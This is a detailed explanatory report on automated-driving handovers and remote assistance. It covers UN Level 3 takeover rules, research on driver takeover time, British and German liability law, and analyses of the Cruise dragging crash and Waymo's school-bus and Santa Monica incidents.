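The regulation distinguishes planned events, which the system knows about in advance, from unplanned ones. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* (McCall, McGee and colleagues, 2019) divides handovers more finely, into five kinds, based on whether they are scheduled, who starts them and whether there is an emergency. The table matches these kinds to the UN rules.

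| Kind of handover | Example | What the UN rules require or allow |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | The driver's exit is coming up | The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds |
| Unscheduled, started by the car | Roadworks, heavy rain or a load falling from a lorry | The request must come as soon as the car detects the problem |
| Unscheduled, started by the driver | The driver wants to overtake | The driver can take over at any time |
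| Emergency, started by the car | The power supply or the brakes fail | The car may begin to stop immediately |
| Emergency, started by the driver | The driver sees a danger that the car has missed | The driver can take over, but the car may weaken an input that would cause a collision |

Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the American manual, lists many conditions that prompt Drive Pilot to ask the driver to take over, including tunnels, roadworks, darkness, rain, low temperatures, pedestrians near the lane and an emergency vehicle with its siren on. Very dark sunglasses can also make the system unavailable, because its camera has to see the driver's eyes.

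A Level 3 car can issue a takeover request only if it detects the problem, so it can still fail without alerting the driver, as Tesla's supervised system did in fog and glare. According to the manual, Drive Pilot may in rare cases not react when another road user touches the car, so it may not issue a request even after a minor collision.

### From the first warning to a standstill

If Drive Pilot knows that a suitable stretch of road is about to end, the lights on the steering wheel change from turquoise to yellow and the display counts down the remaining distance. This gives the driver time to put down a laptop and look around. When something unexpected happens, the sequence starts with the request itself:

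1. The steering-wheel lights pulse red, a warning tone sounds and a message tells the driver to take full control. Under the UN rules, the car's own screens must stop showing films or other entertainment at this point. The car cannot do the same to a book or a phone in the driver's hand.
2. If the driver does not respond, the tones become more frequent and the seat belt tightens. The UN rules require a stronger warning within four seconds, including one that the driver can feel unless the car is already stationary.
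3. After at most ten seconds, Drive Pilot brakes briefly as a last warning, switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill. The driver can still cancel the stop by taking over.
4. Once stationary, the car applies its parking brake, unlocks the doors and, if possible, calls Mercedes-Benz's emergency centre.

Under the UN rules, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins the stopping manoeuvre, whereas Mercedes-Benz treats ten seconds as the maximum wait. The UN minimum applies except after a severe failure of the vehicle or the driving system, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure, when the car may begin to stop immediately.

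A car travels a long way in that time. The distances below assume that it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the maximum normally intended for this manoeuvre under the UN rules.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 525 m |

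For a planned exit at 130 km/h, the car has to issue its takeover request at least half a kilometre before the exit, unless it slows down first. It can do that with a map, but its sensors may not detect an unexpected obstacle that far away. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, it will get there in about 5.5 seconds. Braking to a stop at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres, so the car has to start braking within about two seconds, when many drivers would still be looking up from their screens.

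For this reason, the system has to keep driving after it issues the request and brake for the obstacle itself. The UN rules require it to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, and to brake or swerve in an emergency. Mercedes-Benz's (2023) safety report states that Drive Pilot does not rely on the driver to deal with an urgent hazard. The ten seconds give the driver time to take over in an orderly way, while the car remains in charge of avoiding a crash. The American manual is less clear, because it also tells the driver to be ready to take control "immediately".

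If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops, which can be dangerous depending on where it does so. UN rules allow a system to operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while stopping, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The American version of Drive Pilot cannot change lanes, so it stops in its current lane.

### How the car checks that the driver is ready

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or in the back seat. Under the UN rules, the car must issue a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has found fewer than two of these signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

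Together, these limits could let a car drive for 55 seconds before it begins to stop if its driver loses consciousness just after passing the checks. The driver could count as available for another 30 seconds, the warning could then last 15 seconds, and the request to take over could last ten. In that time the car would travel about 900 metres at 60 km/h or 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. A good camera would probably notice closed eyes much sooner, and the system can still brake for other cars in the meantime.

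The system also checks the driver during handover. If a driver responds to a request to take over just by holding the wheel, the system may switch off only once it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. It can't detect whether the driver has understood the traffic.

To guard against mode confusion, the UN rules also forbid the system from automatically handing over to a lesser feature that keeps steering or controlling the speed when it switches off. In the American version of Drive Pilot, by contrast, if the driver switches the system off with the buttons on the wheel, the car's Level 2 distance and steering features come on if the driver had selected them beforehand. Mercedes-Benz uses turquoise lights for Level 3 and green for Level 2 to make the difference easier to see.

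### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover. They were slower if they had been doing a visual task, and slower still if they were holding a device.

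The 2.7-second average may understate how long drivers take when nothing is urgent, because many experiments put an obstacle just ahead, which forces drivers to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed that pressure in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Their 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, and reading a magazine made them slower and less consistent. This suggests that some alert drivers would let a ten-second request run out, especially if they could see no danger. Even if only 1% did, a fleet that issued 10,000 requests a day would make 100 unnecessary motorway stops a day.

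Sleepiness is harder to manage, because the activities that slow a takeover can also keep a driver awake. In *Asleep at the automated wheel* (2019), Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues tested 60 people in a driving simulator, some of them short of sleep. People using automation with nothing else to do began to look tired after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and only after about 40 minutes.

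When asked to take over, drivers who were short of sleep took 3.2 seconds on average to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for those who were tired only from the long drive. The difference is small, but the sleep-deprived drivers' times varied much more, and the slowest drivers matter most for safety. Letting drivers watch a film may therefore be safer than having them watch an empty road, provided that the car can switch the film off.

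### Why a fast reaction is not yet a good decision

Suppose a car asks the driver to take over because roadworks have closed its lane. One driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into a motorcycle in the next lane. Another looks up, checks the mirror, lets the motorcycle pass and takes over after six seconds. The first driver has the shorter takeover time but causes a crash that the car would probably have avoided by braking.

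In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave people in a driving simulator either five or seven seconds to take over before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster because they had less time, but they generally drove worse, checking the mirrors less and braking more.

Drivers can also take much longer to regain steady steering than their first reaction suggests. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that when automation switched off because drivers were looking away from the road, they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. A driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead may therefore pass the UN rules' check long before they are driving normally again.

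Newer experiments vary the situation as well as the driver's task. For *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology had each participant do nine takeovers in a simulator. The car asked them to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a crash scene. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty, as in the same kind of experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). The researchers recorded both how participants drove and how they experienced the takeover. Adaptive time budgets are meant to give drivers more time when they need it. That seems sensible for planned handovers, but a car can't always delay an unexpected hazard.

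Two experiments from 2026 also look beyond the driver's speed. *When Context Dominates* (2026) tests two types of hazard at each of three levels of mental load, to separate the effect of the road from that of the task. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) varies the driver's activity, the amount of warning and the form of the request as a car approaches roadworks. In that experiment, pressing the brake pedal immediately gives the driver full control. But under the UN rules, braking switches off the system only if the driver is also holding the wheel, so the system would keep steering if a startled driver stamped on the pedal with their hands off the wheel.

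These results may not apply to real owners. The Delft participants knew they were in a takeover experiment and were told to take over at once, and each request came only 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. An owner who has had no request for weeks and is halfway through a film may well respond more slowly and less calmly.

### Who is responsible before, during and after a request

A driver who is allowed to look away needs to know who is responsible for the car's mistakes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person at the wheel a new legal role, the *user-in-charge*, and makes a company responsible for how the car drives itself. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, the person who switches on the system is still legally the driver but may look away.

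| Stage | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, but must stay fit to drive | The driver may look away but must stay alert enough to take over, including when it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended |
| During a request | The protection continues until the user takes control or the time allowed runs out | The driver must take over without undue delay |
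| Afterwards | A user who takes over is responsible as a driver; one who fails to respond loses the protection | The driver is responsible for how they drive, and a court may also ask whether they took over too late |

Suppose a car passes a temporary speed sign too fast, six seconds after asking the user to take over. If the British time limit is ten seconds, the user has committed no speeding offence. In Germany, a court might have to decide whether six seconds was an undue delay. The British rule is easier to apply because it protects the user for a clearly defined period. The length of that period therefore matters, and the Act leaves it to the requirements for each approved system.

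German and British law differ more on errors that produce no takeover request. If Drive Pilot fails to react to a minor collision, a German driver who feels the impact must respond. Under British law, users are not generally expected to spot the system's driving errors. The German rule may prevent some crashes, but it can also make drivers responsible for judging whether a failure was obvious, after the law has allowed them to look at something else. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

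Victims in both countries can be compensated before this question is settled. In Britain, the insurer pays first and can then seek the money from the company at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The question still matters for criminal charges and for who bears the final cost, so the car has to record when it asked the driver to take over and when control passed between them. The British system is not yet fully in force; the government planned to complete it in the second half of 2027.

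### The case for skipping Level 3

Waymo decided against this kind of handover more than a decade ago. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had filmed employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while testing an early motorway system. The company concluded that people who had lost track of the traffic could not safely take over, and turned to cars that need no driver. Ford and Volvo also said at the time that they would skip Level 3.

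Google had told the employees in the videos to watch the road, so the videos show how supervised driving fails and are weaker evidence against Level 3 than they seem. A Level 3 system is designed for drivers who look away, and it has to stay in control until they are ready to take over. This is much harder to engineer but fairer to the driver.

Mercedes-Benz made handovers work by limiting the conditions in which its system can drive. Its safety report describes duplicate steering, braking, power and computing systems, so that a single fault does not disable the car during a handover. The company also tested how more than a thousand people interacted with the system in simulators. But each restriction that makes a handover safer also makes the system less useful. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) concludes that BMW's rival system managed the handover problem without solving it.

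### What is on sale in late 2026

Private buyers in Germany and the United States apparently can no longer order a new Level 3 car. Until early 2026, only Mercedes-Benz and BMW offered one in Germany, according to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the revised S-Class. This removed the only such system for private cars in the United States, Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW planned to drop its Personal Pilot L3, which had been on sale for about two years, when it updated the 7 Series in late April.

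electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the two companies' decisions to expensive technology that drivers could use in only a few situations. Neither company blamed crashes. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h. BMWBlog adds that it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry weather below 3°C, and that BMW found demand too low for it to be profitable. Customers were also unimpressed by the restrictions on Mercedes's Drive Pilot and by having to be ready to take over within seconds, according to Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*.

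American law was another obstacle for Mercedes-Benz, which told WardsAuto that it had to seek approval state by state. It offered Drive Pilot only in California and Nevada. Drive Pilot's replacement can handle city streets and change lanes, but it is a Level 2 system without full backups for steering, braking and power. It may be a better product, but it brings back the problem of errors that come without warning.

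Mercedes-Benz still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to other large vehicles, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Japanese makers have chosen an advanced form of Level 2 for their next cars, which they plan to sell from fiscal 2027, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan*.

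China is moving towards Level 3 more quickly. In December 2025, its regulators conditionally approved two models, from Changan and Arcfox, but only for use by designated fleet companies on certain roads. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen had only reached road testing in the city of Hefei by October 2026 and was aiming for deliveries in 2027, although Carscoops had announced a debut that July in *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026).

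New international rules may make the next attempt easier. In June 2026, a UN forum approved regulations for automated driving systems in general, including cars without a steering wheel. The new UN Regulation could not take effect before about the end of the year, because countries have six months to object to it (United Nations, 2026), although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The new rules rely more on each maker's own safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Under a related proposal, a lane-keeping system approved this way would no longer have to meet Regulation 157. Regulators would then have to judge whether a maker's evidence shows that ordinary drivers can take over safely,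 and the experiments on takeover quality would matter more than a low average reaction time.

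## The Cruise crash in San Francisco: a wrong move after the collision

A Level 4 car has no driver to hand over to, so after a collision its software must determine whether the car stays put or moves out of traffic. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, moved when it should have stayed put. A human driver's Nissan had hit a woman and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with severe injuries.

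Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Both reports appear in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). They rely mostly on Cruise's own records and staff, and Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline and read them more critically.

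### From the crossing to the final stop

At about 9:29 pm, the taxi and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the lights changed, the woman stepped onto the crossing at the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

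| Seconds | Taxi's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman stepped onto the crossing |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She left the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the taxi's lane, when the taxi was 21.5 feet from the point where it would hit her |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The taxi began to brake and steer right |
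| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hit her, and its software recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | – | It began to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch between its wheels triggered a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stopped for good |

### Losing track of the woman

The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

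About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether either of them would enter the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, she tumbled over its bonnet and roof, and the taxi's software tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

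Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her, more than two seconds earlier.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and added the time needed to brake to a stop. Like the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, this is slightly too pessimistic. A driver who reacted to the first collision in two seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before impact, just in time. Most drivers would have reacted more slowly, so Exponent's conclusion is probably right. But it does little to excuse a self-driving car, because makers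 of these cars usually cite fast reactions as one of their main advantages.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the type of object, the part of the car that was hit and the likely severity. It worked out which part was hit from where the tracking software had placed the object just before impact.

The woman was lying low and close to the bumper, where the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view. The lidar could still detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a less serious side impact. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Instead, it selected an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre that takes the car to the edge of the road.

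To avoid this error, the software needed to know where the pedestrian was. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have helped, because after a collision the software already treated any object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was even after a side impact. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move over. Getting either the impact location or the map right would probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman argues that some map errors are inevitable, so a car has to behave safely after a crash in spite of them.

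The taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. As it pulled away, the woman's body held it back and a front wheel spun. The software then registered that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, treated this as a loss of driving ability, and slowed the car to a stop. The car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

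Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the crash involved what ISO 21448 calls performance limitations. The taxi detected a collision and alerted Cruise's remote staff within seconds, but it did not wait for them.

### Who could have stopped the car

The taxi was empty, and nobody at Cruise was watching it continuously. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. According to notes from Cruise's interviews with them, one saw her "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

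Cruise's remote staff could talk to people at the scene through the car and keep it stationary, which emergency crews asked them to do eight minutes after the crash. Cruise told regulators that remote staff gave the car no input until it had finished moving. Even a stop button would have helped them little, because a worker who connected at five seconds had 0.8 seconds before the car began to stop by itself. California's test drivers needed slightly longer than that, on average, to respond to an alert.

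The car had started to pull over before any remote staff connected to it. This also undermines an explanation that Cruise staff drafted for NHTSA the next morning, in which pulling over was permissible because remote staff had classed the crash as a minor collision.

Remote staff had time to call an ambulance. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

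Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for a remote worker's confirmation before it moves after a collision. Under that rule, a five-second delay in connecting would have done no harm, because the car would have stayed still. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same suggestion and adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car. That driver would have felt the impact. Exponent itself accepts that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

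### Why neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe

Pulling over is often a good idea. Before the crash, Cruise had been heavily criticised in San Francisco because its stopped cars blocked traffic and emergency crews. A car that stops in a fast lane can also cause a crash, as may have happened to the two Tesla drivers who died after their cars stopped on motorways in 2025. The term "minimal risk condition" obscures the choice between pulling over and stopping in the lane because, as Koopman notes, the state in which the car stops need not be the least dangerous one available.

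The right choice depends on what is around and under the car. Suppose *p* is the chance that someone is trapped or lying against it, *H* is the harm from moving in that case, and *W* is the harm from waiting. Moving is better only if:

*p* × *H* < *W*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that dragging someone is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a city street for a minute. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is under it is below 1 in 10,000. After hitting something it can't identify, it could hardly be that sure. On a fast, dark motorway, waiting might be 100 times as dangerous as on the city street, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 100. A rule to always stay put or always pull over will therefore be wrong in some places.

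The formula is also weak because it relies on the software to estimate *p*, and in the Cruise crash the software had put the woman in the wrong place. The estimate is useful only if it allows for the possibility that the software has misunderstood the collision. One way to check is to ask a person, but that requires a working connection and a free worker, which may be lacking when many cars need help at once.

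Zoox had a related problem in May 2025. An e-scooter rider hit one of its stationary robotaxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, explains that the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car when the car's speed was below 0.5 metres per second.

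Zoox says collisions at higher speeds are less of a concern, partly because a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. This backup is sensible because it doesn't depend on tracking the person. But Cruise's staff also got an alert within seconds, so the backup would protect someone under the car only if the car waited for staff to respond.

### What Cruise withheld and what it cost

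A company can also intervene by taking its whole fleet off the road. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief operating officer and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless cars kept running with the same defect until Cruise paused them all on 26 October. Zoox, by contrast, paused its driverless cars for about two weeks after its much less serious incident.

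Regulators might have acted sooner if they had known about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a video of the whole event rather than describe what happened. Poor internet connections probably prevented NHTSA and the California DMV from seeing the end properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to them. City officials, who saw the video without interruptions that afternoon, noticed that the car moved a second time and asked about it. Meanwhile, Cruise kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

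Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. However, the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. The firm also heard second-hand accounts that a Cruise employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the missing information. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems, as described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records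 that Cruise had stopped operating altogether by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

### Santa Monica: a collision that left no time for an override

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed quickly between that car and the large Chevrolet in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

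Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Slowing that much takes about 0.7 seconds under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared. A remote worker could not have helped, even one watching only this car. At Waymo's median delay for its American centres, sending the picture and returning the command would have taken 0.3 seconds in total, not counting the worker's reaction time. A driver in the car would not have had that delay, but even test drivers, on average, react too slowly to have matched the software.

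Waymo estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The Robot Report notes that this is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. The figure is plausible, but Waymo apparently assumed that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph.

A person might have been driving more slowly to begin with. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and raises the question of whether the car was cautious enough. Small differences in speed matter because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph. The speed limit was 15 mph in a zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. At that speed, a car braking equally hard from the same place would have stopped just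 short of the point of impact. The girl might still have run into it, but probably with less force.

Human help became useful once the car had stopped. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The woman in San Francisco needed events to happen in that order, but this case was much easier because it was daylight and the girl had walked away from the car. The NTSB's account does not establish whether the software would have kept the car still by itself if the girl had been lying underneath.

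## Waymo at school buses, floods and closed roads: help that is wrong or never requested

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped and requested help from a person before moving on, which Cruise's taxi had not done. The person gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Waymo's cars have also made mistakes without human advice at school buses, in floodwater and on closed roads, and the company has responded by restricting or updating its whole fleet.

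### A wrong answer in Austin

The sequence below comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that the agency may revise.

1. At about 7:55 am, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. It was daylight and the road was dry.
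2. The Waymo, heading east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires.
3. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

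There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't include how long the worker took to answer, what the worker could see or why the answer was "No". The prompt may have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a worker who doubted either could answer "No". The four cars that had already driven past may also have led the worker to think that the bus wasn't loading.

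Six vehicles passed the bus, and apparently five of them had human drivers. So the Waymo was no worse than the traffic around it, but it had been right to stop and would probably have remained stopped if the worker had answered correctly.

### Why the car believed the worker

The software had enough evidence of a loading school bus to stop the car and mention the bus in its prompt. But it presumably sent the prompt because its confidence was low, which is a good reason for it to rely on a human's answer.

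Suppose the software estimates an 80% chance that the signals are active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time (both numbers are invented). In 1,000 of these encounters, the signals are active in 800, and the worker wrongly answers "No" in 8 of those. In the other 200, the worker correctly answers "No" 198 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is therefore 8 in 206, or about 4%.

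At those odds, it is reasonable to believe the worker, but it may not be reasonable to drive on. With a 4% chance that the bus is loading, moving is the worse choice if passing a loading bus does, on average, more than about 25 times as much harm as waiting. Passing could kill a child, whereas waiting usually delays the car by about a minute. A second worker who independently gave the same answer would cut the chance to about 0.04%, although two people looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake. The car could also have waited until its own cameras showed the stop arms folding away.

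Waymo and the other companies that answered Senator Markey assured him that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but his office cited a school bus incident in Austin as evidence against them. Both could be right if the cars check advice only for some kinds of danger. Software can compare a suggested path with the objects around the car and reject any path that would hit one. But in Austin the worker gave the car information rather than a path, and that information apparently cancelled the rule that was keeping the car still. If a child had stepped out, the car would probably have tried to brake, but braking then may be too late, which is why the law requires drivers to stop before any child appears.

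NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked what role remote assistance plays at stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the worker uses to decide that the car may proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents, and documents on how Waymo changes the interface its workers use. The deadline was 20 January, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The Austin worker gave the wrong answer eight days earlier.

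### Errors the cars made by themselves

NHTSA's investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo with no safety driver came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then steered briefly right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed children getting off, the barrier arm at the front of the bus and the extended stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

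Waymo described one cause, unrelated to remote advice, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has to keep the car still for a school bus with its signals on, but it also has to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that used a new method to predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that was stopping or had stopped for a bus as being in the way, and drove it on to clear the road.

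Perception worked in these cases, since the car had recognised the bus and begun to yield. The error started in prediction, and the planning software then prioritised the less important rule. The filing contains no mention of a request for help, and a car is unlikely to request help when its software has determined that the car is blocking a bus.

The first event that Waymo later linked to this defect also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that more cars were passing buses. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then, police or school authorities had issued 12 citations connected with the defect, and the fleet had driven roughly 16 million miles since the first event. On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so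 none had to go to a workshop.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman asked whether the errors were old ones that nobody had caught or new ones that had slipped through testing. According to the filing, this defect was new. Waymo uses its mileage as evidence of safety, but the more than 100 million miles its cars had driven by July 2025 could not reveal an error that the company introduced in August.

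### Incidents after the fix

The Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17. In one incident, a car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Government Technology reports that the district concluded the updates were "clearly not working as intended". By early January, the district knew of 20 incidents in that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

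On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The agency has not concluded that the fix failed, and it kept the total number of incidents confidential.

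Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. Cars ran the faulty software for about nine weeks, then the fixed software for about 24 school weeks before the summer holidays. If, hypothetically, there were 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by almost half. A fix that only halved the rate would still be a poor one.

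The later incidents may also have had different causes. On 12 January, the car stayed where it was until a remote worker wrongly told it that the signals were off. The November update, which was meant to stop the car from driving on to clear the way, may therefore have worked that time. A remote worker's mistake needs a different fix, such as a clearer prompt, better training or a second opinion. NHTSA will need to separate the car's errors from the workers' before it can judge the recall.

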